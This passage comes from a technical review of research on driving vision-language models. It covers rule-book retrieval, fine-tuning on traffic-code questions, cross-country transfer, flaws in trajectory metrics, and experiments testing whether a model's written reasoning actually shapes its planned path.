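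Ma and colleagues had five open models reason step by step, then gave them passages from the original rule books, and finally fine-tuned them. At Level 5, the rule books added 4 to 5 percentage points and fine-tuning added 17 to 24. With all three, even Qwen3-VL-2B reached 54.7%, well above GPT-5 Pro without any of them. The models evidently learn something from practice questions that they don't get from the rule text. It could be how to work through a conflict, the benchmark's order of priority, or the question writer's habits, such as a tendency to avoid making the safest option correct.

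Fine-tuning improved scores at every level, by 15 to 28 points at Level 1 and by similar amounts at Levels 2 to 4. Since the training set included questions from all five levels, these gains don't show that the models learned single rules and then combined them. Training on Level 1 alone and testing on the other levels would test this.

Ma and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning on scenes with three, four or five rules. GPT-5 Pro's accuracy fell from 83.7% with two rules to 61.3% with five when the rules were static and compatible, and from 44.2% to 34.8% when they conflicted. Llama 3.2 (2024) scored 8.7% on conflicts among five rules, just over a third of what guessing would score. If Llama 3.2 gave valid answers, it must have consistently favoured something in the wrong options. A preference for cautious actions could explain this, because the question writer's instructions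 work against such a preference.

Several generations of models have appeared since these tests, so 44% is weak evidence of what the best current models can do. The comparison between rule books and practice questions will probably stay relevant for longer, because it measures what each adds to the same model.

### When the rule changes

More general research on fine-tuning includes a harder test, in which the rules change. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training described so far, with reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and training makes those that earn a high reward more probable. The study trains models on one version of a task and tests them on another with different rules or visuals. One task is to find a route through streets in V-IRL, a simulated environment.

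As training went on, reinforcement learning improved performance on the changed versions. Fine-tuning improved performance on the version used in training but reduced it on the changed ones. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the fine-tuned navigation model became a lookup table from instruction phrases to absolute directions, such as north, and lost the original model's spatial reasoning.

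The same could happen with the traffic code. A model trained on thousands of questions in which turning right on red is legal might learn to answer "go after stopping" whenever a question involves a red light and a right turn. It would then give that answer even when the prompt states that the city bans such turns.

The result may not carry over fully. Neither task in the study is about traffic law. Its models also practised one version of the rules, whereas IDKB and DriveCombo contain rules from several countries, which may lead a model to take account of which rule applies. Fine-tuning worked poorly in the study when the visuals changed, but all four of Wei and colleagues' models improved somewhat on real photographs. Finally, the study's reinforcement learning came after a round of fine-tuning, which the models still needed to produce answers in a stable format.

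*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on text that the model itself writes. DriveOPD also trains on the model's own text, although it uses a teacher's probabilities instead of a reward. It may therefore be less prone to memorisation than ordinary fine-tuning on marked answers, but only a test on unseen questions could confirm this.

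### Other countries' rules

Crossing a border is the most demanding test because familiar cues change their meaning, and models without extra training often fail it. In *GeoDrive-Bench*, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 96.4% of the perception questions about the United States but only 15.6% of those about Japan. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must have been choosing particular wrong answers on the Japanese questions, for example by reading a Japanese stop sign as a yield sign, probably because it was applying another country's rule.

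A model can recognise the country and still choose the wrong sign. In one example, InternVL3 had to identify the school warning sign used in each of four countries. It identified every country correctly from details such as Japanese writing and Indian auto-rickshaws, but it still chose a yellow diamond for the United Kingdom, India and China, which is wrong for all three.

Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the Japanese perception questions rose from 15.6% to 94.5% when the prompt included the relevant Japanese rule. The model had not been trained on these questions, so the increase is some evidence that it can use a rule given in the prompt. However, the high scores without images suggest that it could answer some questions by finding the option that matched the text.

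DriveCombo shows a smaller gap between countries. The six proprietary models that Ma and colleagues tested averaged 86.3% on single American rules, 83.6% on British ones, 79.1% on Australian ones and 73.9% on Japanese ones. Britain also drives on the left, so that can't fully explain the lower Australian and Japanese scores. More American and British material in the models' original training might explain part of the difference, although the models also scored well on Chinese rules, at 85.9%.

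*GeoDrive-Bench* sorted about 500 errors by hand to see what DriveOPD changed. Before training, 84% of InternVL3-8B's sampled errors on Japan came from not using the correct local rule. Afterwards the share was 34%, and misread images and faulty reasoning accounted for a larger share. These errors come from questions that the model had practised. A test of a new jurisdiction would instead leave one country's scenes and questions out of training, give the model that country's handbook, and see whether it still answers with neighbouring countries' rules.

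## Whether question training changes the predicted or planned path

Fine-tuning a model on questions about the traffic code improves its answers, at least to questions like those in its training data, but the path it plans may improve, get worse or stay the same. Researchers test this by comparing the paths a model plans with and without the question training. Almost all of these comparisons are open-loop tests, which score a path by how closely it matches a recorded driver's, not by whether it obeys the traffic code.

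### How open-loop tests score a path

If the planned position at a given moment is (x̂, ŷ) and the recorded one is (x, y), the L2 error is the straight-line distance √((x̂ − x)² + (ŷ − y)²). Researchers often report this error after one, two and three seconds, along with the average of the three. The average displacement error is the same distance averaged over all the points on the path, and the final displacement error is the distance at the last point.

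Motion predictors usually output several possible paths, because a car near a junction might turn or go straight. Their score counts only the path closest to the one the car took. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path came close enough, for example within 2 metres.

None of these measures depends on where the stop line is. Suppose a car approaches a red light with the stop line 10.5 metres ahead, and the recorded driver brakes just in time. Under plan A the car brakes earlier than the driver did, and under plan B it brakes too late.

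| | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Average L2 error | Final error | Stops before the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded car | 6 m | 9 m | 10 m | | | Yes |
| Plan A | 4 m | 6.5 m | 7.5 m | 2.33 m | 2.5 m | Yes |
| Plan B | 6 m | 9.5 m | 12 m | 0.83 m | 2.0 m | No |

Plan A's errors are 2, 2.5 and 2.5 metres, and plan B's are 0, 0.5 and 2 metres. Plan B runs the red light, but its average error is about a third of plan A's. With a threshold of 2 metres, only plan A would count as a miss. A model that switched from plan A to plan B would lower its average L2 error by 1.5 metres but commit a violation it had avoided.

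### Planning after driving-test questions

Wei and colleagues tested transfer on nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 recorded 20-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They fine-tuned two vision-language models on DriveQA alone, then had them plan paths without any training in planning. Ma and colleagues later published a similar comparison for DriveCombo. The table gives the L2 errors in metres. The last column gives each average, recalculated from the three errors.

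| Model | Question training | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Published average | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | None, as reported by Wei and colleagues | 1.49 | 3.38 | 4.09 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | None, as reported by Ma and colleagues | 1.66 | 3.54 | 4.54 | 3.24 | 3.25 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | DriveQA | 1.30 | 3.46 | 3.98 | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | DriveCombo | 1.27 | 3.29 | 3.92 | 2.68 | 2.83 |
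| InternVL-2.5 | None | 1.66 | 3.36 | 4.15 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| InternVL-2.5 | DriveQA | 1.30 | 3.08 | 3.73 | 2.71 | 2.70 |
| InternVL-2.5 | DriveCombo | 1.26 | 3.03 | 3.58 | 2.53 | 2.62 |

DriveQA training lowered LLaVA's average error by only 2%, from 2.98 to 2.91 metres, and its error after two seconds rose slightly. InternVL's error fell at all three time points, and its average fell by 11%, from 3.06 to 2.71 metres. The published figures have no margins of error, so LLaVA's small change could easily be noise.

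Ma and colleagues report that training on their DriveCombo corpus reduces the L2 error by 17.3%, which matches the published averages for both LLaVA and InternVL. This result needs more caution because, in their March 2026 preprint, the averages for the DriveCombo-trained models don't match the errors they summarise. Recalculating the averages gives reductions of about 13% for LLaVA and 14% for InternVL.

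LLaVA's starting error is also uncertain. The preprint reports an average error of 3.24 metres for the untrained model, whereas Wei and colleagues measured 2.98. All other figures that appear in both papers are identical. Measured from the lower starting error, DriveCombo's improvement for LLaVA shrinks to about 5%. Its advantage over DriveQA is also less than 0.1 metres for both models.

The published comparisons give only one combined figure for Boston and Singapore. Splitting the results by city would be an easy way to look for an effect of the rules, because DriveQA teaches American rules and traffic in Singapore keeps left. If the models plan better because they know the rules, DriveQA should help more in Boston than in Singapore. An equal improvement in both cities would probably have another cause.

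### Choosing an action

Wei and colleagues also used BDD-OIA, a set of street scenes in which a model must choose the actions open to the driver, such as going forward or stopping, and give the reasons. The model doesn't plan a path, so this is closer to applying a rule than to acting on it. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's choices that are correct with the share of correct choices it finds. Mean F1 gives every action or reason equal weight, while overall F1 pools all the choices, so common ones count for more. The table shows the results for InternVL-2.5.

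| Training | Actions, mean F1 | Actions, overall F1 | Reasons, mean F1 | Reasons, overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither dataset | 0.295 | 0.554 | 0.062 | 0.222 |
| DriveQA only | 0.223 | 0.410 | 0.155 | 0.185 |
| BDD-OIA only | 0.491 | 0.707 | 0.287 | 0.502 |
| Both | 0.529 | 0.733 | 0.310 | 0.545 |

Training on DriveQA alone made the model worse at choosing actions. The model's mean score for reasons more than doubled, but its overall score for reasons fell. This may be because the model learned to name rarer reasons, such as particular signs, but became worse at recognising common ones.

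Adding DriveQA to BDD-OIA training, which covers the task itself, raised the model's mean F1 for actions from 0.491 to 0.529. That is a gain of about 0.04, compared with about 0.20 from BDD-OIA training alone. The questions may therefore be a useful supplement to training on choosing actions, but they didn't replace it.

In discussing the limits of their work, Wei and colleagues write that knowledge from text does transfer to dynamic settings in nuScenes. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that models can't yet absorb rules from text and use them well when deciding what to do. The conclusion fits their results better. Their nuScenes test doesn't separate the effect of handbook questions from that of picture questions, so it can't show that the text helped. They also describe nuScenes as generally uneventful, with minimal signage, which makes it a poor test of the effect of knowing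 the rules.

### Giving the answers to a motion predictor

Li and colleagues took a different approach with Motion-LLaVA, the model they fine-tuned on WOMD-Reasoning. Instead of having it plan a path, they passed its answers to a separate motion predictor, MultiPath++:

1. Motion-LLaVA answers questions about how each road user will interact with the ego car.
2. A text encoder turns each answer into a list of numbers.
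3. An added layer in MultiPath++ combines these numbers with the past movements of the road user in question.
4. MultiPath++ predicts where the road users will go, and the score counts the best of six paths.

Motion-LLaVA's answers reduced MultiPath++'s final displacement error from 1.27 to 1.18 metres and its miss rate from 12.59% to 11.69%, or about 7% each. The answers evidently help with forecasting, but this may not be because they contain knowledge of the rules. Motion-LLaVA's training answers drew on what happened three seconds later, so it learned to forecast what drivers would do, whether or not the law required it. MultiPath++ in effect receives a second forecast in words, and combining forecasts often improves accuracy.

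A general model without training on traffic rules can also help a motion predictor. In *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models*, Luo, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave camera images to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and asked about each road user's type, signals and likely next action. They also asked about the weather, time of day, type of road and whether the car was approaching an intersection. They then gave the answers to a motion predictor called Wayformer. On Waymo's data, this reduced Wayformer's final displacement error from 1.111 to 1.084 metres and its miss rate from 11.9% to 11.3%. In the hardest tenth of scenes, the final error fell by 8.5%.

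The answers about the scene as a whole alone reduced the final error to 1.086 metres, almost the full improvement. Weather, time of day, road type and a nearby intersection can all affect how people drive, but none of them indicates who has priority.

This doesn't fully explain the improvement from Motion-LLaVA. Gemini's answers contain information from camera images, which Wayformer didn't receive, whereas Motion-LLaVA uses the same kind of motion data as MultiPath++. Li and colleagues could test whether the answers about yielding matter by passing on only the answers to factual questions, or by assigning the answers about interactions to the wrong scenes.

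They also write that Motion-LLaVA "perfectly learns" to plan in compliance with traffic rules. Their evidence is three selected text answers, with no planned paths and no count of violations. In all three, the ego car keeps going and doesn't have to yield to anyone, so a model that always answered "continue through the intersection" would have done just as well.

### Questions about the consequences of a path

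*OmniDrive* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) supplies the labeled examples of forbidden driving that recordings lack by creating alternative paths for nuScenes scenes. The researchers grouped the recorded paths into typical manoeuvres, such as stopping, accelerating and turning left, and placed these in each scene as candidates. A program checked whether each candidate would hit an object, leave the road or run a red light. For rules that the annotations didn't cover, GPT-4 judged the manoeuvre from the camera images.

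GPT-4 then turned the results into questions and answers. One question is what could happen if the driver accelerated and turned left. The answer is that the car would enter a lane meant for traffic from another direction and could collide with an oncoming vehicle. Other questions are about what is in the scene, which objects need attention or what the best next action is.

Wang and colleagues trained a vision-language model called Omni-L with and without these questions. The collision and road-edge figures measure how often the planned path would hit a recorded object or cross the edge of the road.

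| Training of Omni-L | Average L2 error | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 2.43 m | 3.22% | 3.90% |
| Paths and questions | 2.34 m | 1.90% | 3.29% |

The questions reduced the L2 error by only 4% but collisions by 41%, so measuring only the L2 error would have missed most of the benefit. A model with a lower L2 error can also be more dangerous. Omni-Q, another model that Wang and colleagues trained on the same questions, had an L2 error of 1.98 metres, lower than Omni-L's, but its collision rate of 3.79% was twice as high.

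A planner with fewer collisions may still run red lights. The planning test didn't count red-light violations, so it doesn't show how often Omni-L's own plans ran a red light. When asked directly about candidate paths, Omni-L identified 63% of those that ran a red light, and 59% of its red-light warnings were correct.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model loses some of its general ability when trained only to output paths, and that the gain came from the questions preventing this loss. If so, questions unrelated to traffic rules might have helped too. Some of the answers also state the recorded path and explain why it is safe, which gives the model extra practice at the task it is tested on.

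### The same planner with different kinds of questions

The most informative comparison comes from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*. They collected 20,000 clips from several US cities in which something unusual, such as roadworks or a pedestrian in the road, made the recorded car change its behaviour. Their planner, nuVLA, combines a small vision-language model with a separate network that outputs a five-second path. They trained six versions on the same clips and recorded paths, and varied only the additional annotations:

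- Spatial annotations describe where things are, how far away they are and how they are moving.
- Decision annotations describe what the recorded driver did and give reasons for it.
- Counterfactual annotations rate other possible actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. Breaking a traffic rule counts as unsafe.

The models didn't write any reasoning during the test, so the annotations could affect the path only through the trained weights. Huang and colleagues combine five measures into a planning score:

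score = NC × DA × (0.3 × EP + 0.2 × Comf + 0.5 × HL)

NC measures how well the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DA measures how well it stays on the drivable surface. EP measures progress along the route, Comf measures comfort, and HL measures similarity to the recorded driver. The published scores run from 0 to 100.

| Additional annotations | Planning score | Average displacement error |
|---|---|---|
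| None | 64.98 | 1.937 m |
| Spatial | 70.64 | 1.597 m |
| Decision | 70.91 | 1.676 m |
| Spatial and decision | 71.63 | 1.608 m |
| Decision and counterfactual | 72.04 | 1.614 m |
| All three | 73.09 | 1.555 m |

All the annotations together raised the score by 8.1 points and reduced the error by 20%. Since every version had the same clips, architecture and recorded paths, this is good evidence that such training can change a planned path.

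The improvement is much weaker evidence that the model learned rules. Spatial annotations alone produced 70% of the improvement in the score and 89% of the improvement in the error, although they describe positions and movements rather than what the law requires. Adding the other two types of annotation raised the score by another 2.5 points. That extra gain might partly reflect knowledge of rules, but it could also come from the decision annotations, which describe what the driver did. A vision-language model wrote them with access to the recorded future path, so they partly restate in words the path that the planner has to reproduce.

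Decision annotations alone also raised the score by almost 6 points, and adding spatial annotations raised it by only 0.7 more. The two types seem to provide much the same benefit, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the improvement.

The planning score has no term for traffic lights, stop signs or right of way. If plan B from the earlier example ran the red light without causing a collision or leaving the road, it would still get full marks for NC and DA. It would also score higher than plan A on progress and probably on similarity to the recorded driver.

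Huang and colleagues also tested the fully trained model on NAVSIM, another driving benchmark, without further training. It scored 72.73, compared with 81.95 for a version trained on NAVSIM. They don't report a NAVSIM score for a version trained on the nuReasoning clips without annotations, so it's unclear whether the annotations help on unfamiliar data or only on more clips from the same collection.

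### What else could explain the improvements

Besides teaching rules, the questions in DriveQA and DriveCombo give a model practice at looking at roads, cars and signs. LLaVA and InternVL are general models, so almost any driving pictures might help them judge distances and recognise lanes. The spatial annotations in nuReasoning show how large such an effect can be.

Training may also teach a model to write its output correctly. Huang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B, a general vision-language model, to predict where other road users would go over the next five seconds. Fine-tuning reduced its average error from 426 metres to 16 metres. No ordinary car travels 426 metres in five seconds, so many of the answers before fine-tuning probably used the wrong scale or coordinate system. DriveQA's answers are letters and explanations, so training on them doesn't give a model direct practice at writing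 coordinates, but it might still make the model follow its instructions more consistently.

nuScenes has few signs, which limits how much rule knowledge could improve the path. Suppose a traffic rule determined the right path in one scene out of ten, and DriveQA training left the error unchanged in the other nine. To produce InternVL's average improvement of 0.35 metres, the error in that one scene would have to fall by 3.5 metres, which is more than the model's average error before training. Much of the improvement therefore probably came in scenes of ordinary driving.

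In ordinary driving, the car's own motion is often enough to predict its path. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, Ego-MLP, a small network that receives the car's motion but no camera images, has an average L2 error of 0.35 metres on nuScenes. Omni-L, a vision-language model trained on questions about running red lights, has an error of 2.34 metres without the car's motion and 0.40 metres with it. Ego-MLP therefore comes closer to the recorded paths even though it can't detect a red light. Wang and colleagues add that large language models overfit to the car's own motion especially easily. If a model receives its recent speed, question training could lower its L2 error just by making it continue at that speed more consistently.

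The DriveQA and DriveCombo comparisons can't separate these explanations from knowledge of the rules, because they lack a control model trained on an equal number of driving questions that don't involve rules. For DriveQA, researchers could keep the same simulated images, multiple-choice format and amount of training, but ask which car is red or how many cars are waiting. If the control model's paths improved as much as those of the model trained on rules, the rules would not have contributed to the gain. The spatial version of nuVLA is close to such a control, but its annotations differ from the others in number and format as well as in content.

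Both groups would also need to be tested in scenes where a rule determines the path, with violations counted alongside the L2 error. A third group could train on reversed rules, such as yielding to the car on the left at an all-way stop. If it then planned to yield to the car on the left, the content of the questions must have influenced the driving.

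## Whether a model's stated reasoning determines its driving

Many recent driving models write reasoning, such as "the car on the right has priority, so wait at the line", before they output a path. Training on questions about the traffic code could improve driving by improving this text (the text route) or by changing weights that the model also uses to plan (the weight route).

The two routes need different experiments. To test the text route, researchers edit or delete the text that a trained model has written and check whether its path changes. This doesn't measure how question training changed the weights, because the weights are the same before and after the edit. A model could drive more lawfully because of the questions it trained on even if its written reasoning had no effect on its path. To test the weight route, researchers need to compare two models, one trained with the questions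 and one without.

### Planning without reasoning or images

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) builds a corpus called DriveMind from nuPlan, a large set of recorded drives. Each of its roughly 50,000 samples has camera images, a text input, written reasoning and the recorded path for the next three seconds. The text input gives the car's speed, its movement over the past three seconds and the next point on its route. GPT-4.1 had access to the recorded path when it wrote the reasoning, so the reasoning explains what the driver did, as in WOMD-Reasoning.

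The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on several versions of the corpus, each with different parts removed, and tested the resulting models on 14 types of scene. The table shows nuPlan's scores, which run from 0 to 100, for three-second plans.

| Training material | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Average displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.6 | 92.4 | 0.33 m |
| No reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 | 0.33 m |
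| No reasoning or images | 92.9 | 92.5 | 0.32 m |
| No motion history | 82.8 | 87.9 | 0.78 m |
| No motion history or current speed | 57.7 | 81.3 | 2.04 m |
| No motion history, current speed or route | 54.6 | 79.2 | 2.26 m |

Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, made almost no difference to the scores. Removing the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. In scenes where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, the model without images scored 95.1 in the closed-loop test, against 95.3 for the full model. It can't detect the pedestrian, but it does have the car's motion, and a stationary car usually stays stationary a little longer.

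Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan. Their results fit that conclusion but also show that their test depends little on the scene. If a model doesn't need images to do well on the test, a rule that depends on what the images show can't help it much there. The closed-loop score covers collisions, staying on the road, direction of travel, speed limits, progress and comfort, but not traffic lights, stop signs or right of way. None of the 14 types of test scene is an all-way stop, although the training data include 918 samples from such junctions.

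In a further test, the researchers altered the car's motion in the text input. When they added a sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed, the end of the planned path moved by 5.9 metres on average, more than twice as far as the added speed alone would carry the car. When they mirrored the sideways part of the car's past movement, the plan turned the other way, while the reasoning still supported the original direction in every sample they inspected. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for mentioning relevant lights, signs and road users improved its reasoning, but the added sideways speed still moved the end of the path by 5.8 metres.

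Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that comparing models trained with and without reasoning can't show whether one model's path depends on the content of its own reasoning. This is a fair objection to the comparisons in the table. But Song and colleagues also edited the reasoning of a fixed model, replacing the driving decision in it with an incompatible one from another scene. The open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39.

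That score is too coarse to show whether the edit changed the planned paths. For three-second plans, it counts a miss only if a planned position is more than 6 metres from the recorded one. A plan that takes the car 5 metres past a stop line could still get full marks, so the edit may have changed many paths without changing their scores. Measuring how far the edit moves each path avoids this problem.

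### One edit at an all-way stop

Suppose the model's car and a car on the road to its right stop at an all-way stop at the same moment. The model writes "Yield to the car on the right" and plans to stay at the line for the next three seconds. A researcher replaces the sentence with "Proceed first", keeps the images and the car's motion the same, and has the model plan again. Since any change of wording might shift the path slightly, the researcher also tries a paraphrase of the original, "Let the vehicle on the right go first". The table shows invented results for a model whose path follows the text and for one whose path hardly does.

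| Text before the path | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yield to the car on the right" | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | |
| Paraphrase, either model | 0 m | 0 m | 0.3 m | 0.10 m |
| "Proceed first", path follows the text | 1 m | 4 m | 9 m | 4.67 m |
| "Proceed first", path hardly follows it | 0 m | 0 m | 0.6 m | 0.20 m |

Subtracting the paraphrase's shift gives an effect of 4.57 metres for the model that follows the text and 0.10 metres for the other.

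If the edit has only a small effect, the model may be waiting for a good reason, because the other car is on its right, or for a bad one, because its own car was already standing still. Repeating the edit with the other car on the left would distinguish these cases.

| What the path depends on | Car on the right, "yield" | Car on the right, "proceed" | Car on the left, "yield" | Car on the left, "proceed" |
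|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Waits | Goes | Waits | Goes |
| The other car's position | Waits | Waits | Goes | Goes |
| Its own lack of motion | Waits | Waits | Waits | Waits |

If a model drives by its stated reasoning, it breaks the law when the other car is on the right and the reasoning is wrong. A model that responds to the other car's position follows the right-of-way rule regardless of that reasoning, and may have learned to do so from questions about right of way. An experiment that only edited the stated reasoning would find no effect in the second model and could easily miss that it drives lawfully.

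### How four models respond to edited reasoning

Manalu and colleagues made this kind of edit to the reasoning of four vision-language-action models: AutoVLA, ORION, and Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a question-answer corpus based on nuScenes, and 349 recorded events from PhysicalAI-AV, an Nvidia dataset. They deleted the reasoning, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or changed the decision in it. To change the decision, they replaced it with one from another scene, had a language model rewrite it, or negated it with a fixed template.

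The table gives the average shift in metres after subtracting the shift caused by a paraphrase. For comparison, the last column shows how far each model's path moves when the camera images are blank.

| Model and test set | Deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
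| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

Removing the reasoning text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning does. Rewriting ORION's stated decision moves its path no further than a paraphrase does. Both models apparently depend on having some text in the usual place, perhaps because it was always there in training, but its content has little influence.

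Alpamayo-R1 responds clearly to a rewritten decision but only weakly to the other two changes of decision. Alpamayo-1.5 responds to all three, and each shifts its planned path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras does. It seems to use the content of its reasoning when there is some, but deleting the reasoning hardly changes the path.

Even for Alpamayo-1.5, the effect is modest. In the invented example, a path that followed the text moved by 4.57 metres. If fully following the text always moved the path that far, an average of 0.64 metres could mean that the path shifted slightly in every scene or that it fully followed the text in about one scene in seven. The averages don't show which happened, and the difference matters a great deal for safety.

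Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasoning matches the path. When AutoVLA's reasoning described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. The path matched in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about what chance would give.

AutoVLA's reasoning therefore describes its path well but has little effect on it. This may be because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the stated direction and the path. In the Alpamayo models, by contrast, the text has some influence on the path but doesn't reveal its direction. The measure may understate how well their text describes the path, though, because many of their statements concern a small nudge around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left and then returns to its lane can end up on either side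 of where it started.

In the last experiment, the researchers erased from the images the object that a model had given as its reason for acting, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the missing object, so the text does respond to the scene, but the path didn't always change to match. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. The researchers give examples of such mismatches but don't report how often they occur.

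### Reasoning that contradicts the scene

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tried more drastic edits on a single scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced the model's reasoning with five alternatives: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red and the car should brake at once, the car should accelerate, it should turn left, and it should turn right. They also hid the camera images, the car's motion history or both.

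With images available, each of the four models tested produced nearly the same path for all five texts. The text didn't affect Alpamayo-1.5's path even without images or motion history. It affected the path of OpenREAD, another driving model, somewhat when the images were hidden and strongly when the motion history was hidden too. Two general vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, produced unusable paths without images.

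A planner can be right to ignore the text. If the reasoning describes a red light and the camera shows a green one, the planner should rely on the camera. The test would be more informative if the inserted text were correct and the model's own reasoning were wrong, because a planner that ignored the text would then miss useful information.

Alpamayo-1.5 never reacts in this experiment, yet it was the model most sensitive to content in the tests by Manalu and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, since an average over 349 events can show an effect even if the text has none in many of the scenes. Chembu and colleagues limit their conclusion to these four models on this scene.

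A larger comparison also found that models' reasoning often disagrees with their planned path. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 recorded scenes with road closures, accidents, roadworks, bad weather and other unusual conditions. A text classifier extracted the steering and acceleration actions from each model's reasoning, and the researchers compared them with the planned path. All of a model's stated actions matched its path in 14% of scenes for Alpamayo 2, 16% for Alpamayo 1.5, 29% for AutoVLA and 39% for OneVL. The highest share for any model was 50%.

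This standard is strict because one mismatch among four actions fails the whole scene. On average, 56% of Alpamayo 2's stated actions matched its path. If the four actions matched independently at that rate, all four would match in about 10% of scenes. Alpamayo 2 was also the best planner in the comparison, so a model can plan well without following the actions it states.

Wagner and colleagues found that when a driving model's text and its planned path disagreed, carrying out the stated actions with a simple model of vehicle motion typically gave a better plan. Their scores compare a plan with a set of possible manoeuvres and don't measure compliance with the traffic code, but the finding matters for rule questions because a driving model may correctly reason that it should wait and still plan to go. Better answers would then not improve its driving unless something made the path follow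 them.

### Training that ties words to actions

The weak link between text and path may come from the training data. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, point out that when the words in training always describe what the expert driver did, a model can work out the action from the image alone. DriveMind's reasoning likewise always agrees with the recorded path.

SimLingo's training therefore pairs one scene with several instructions, each with its own path. A program takes a moment from a CARLA recording, keeps the other road users on their recorded paths and calculates where the car would go if it sped up, changed lanes, drove towards a traffic cone or crossed a stop line. Some of these actions are dangerous, so the model only plans them. It is also trained to reject unsafe instructions, and a marker in the prompt indicates whether it should follow every instruction or reject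 the unsafe ones.

In a simulated town not used in this training, SimLingo planned a path that matched the instruction in 73.0% of cases. A version trained only on CARLA's standard navigation commands did so in 24.5% of cases according to the paper's results table, or 28.2% according to its text. Language can therefore change the path a model plans if the model needed it to choose the right path during training.

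SimLingo's success at following instructions doesn't show that it follows its own reasoning, because the instructions come from outside. Writing a commentary before planning didn't significantly improve its driving. Chembu and colleagues also asked models to plan for a changed version of a real scene, such as one in which a green light had been red. In 80% of cases, SimLingo gave essentially the same path as for the original scene. But it had trained only on simulated images, and its ordinary plans for these real scenes were poor too, so the result may be due more to the unfamiliar images than to a weak link between its words and actions.

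The same approach could apply to the traffic code. The same image of a red light could appear once with a text that permits right turns on red and once with a text that bans them, with a different path for each. The model would then have to read the rule to plan correctly.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning that rewards good reasoning, a good path and agreement between the two. A large language model grades the reasoning against a reference, checking whether the text describes the right decision and identifies causes visible in the scene. According to Chembu and colleagues, the developers found that rewarding good reasoning alone made the paths worse, and the reward for agreement prevents this.

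Tests by Manalu and colleagues are decent evidence that reinforcement learning made the text have more effect on the path. The version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested was trained without it, while Alpamayo-1.5 has the same architecture and was trained with it. The effect of a negated decision rose from 0.10 metres in Alpamayo-R1 to 0.60 in Alpamayo-1.5, and the effect of a decision from another scene rose from 0.07 to 0.48. But the text didn't become a better guide to whether the path goes left or right, and Alpamayo-1.5 rarely carried out all its stated actions in the unusual scenes collected by Wagner and colleagues.

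*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) summarises two other studies of the Alpamayo models. In one, Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs and found that its path moved 5.3 times as far when its reasoning changed as when it didn't. A change in the reasoning is therefore a useful warning sign, but a larger disturbance could change both the reasoning and the path without either causing the other. In the other study, people judged that reinforcement learning had often improved the paths while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

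Rewarding agreement between a model's stated reasoning and its driving may also make it worse at answering causal questions. On the causal questions in CausalDriveBench, Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, compared with 45.8% for guessing and 70.6% for Cosmos-Reason2, a general model from the family Alpamayo builds on. OpenREAD, whose training rewards correct answers separately from good paths, scored only 2.3 percentage points below its base model. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward for agreement caused Alpamayo's lower score. However, they compare only three models trained with reinforcement learning, and these differ in many other ways. Answers in an unreadable format also counted as wrong.

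### What the edits imply for rule questions

Looking up a rule while driving can affect the path only through the text, because retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. Supplying the correct rule improves the model's answers, but it may not improve the driving if the path hardly depends on the text. DriveReg partly avoids this problem because it removes illegal actions before planning.

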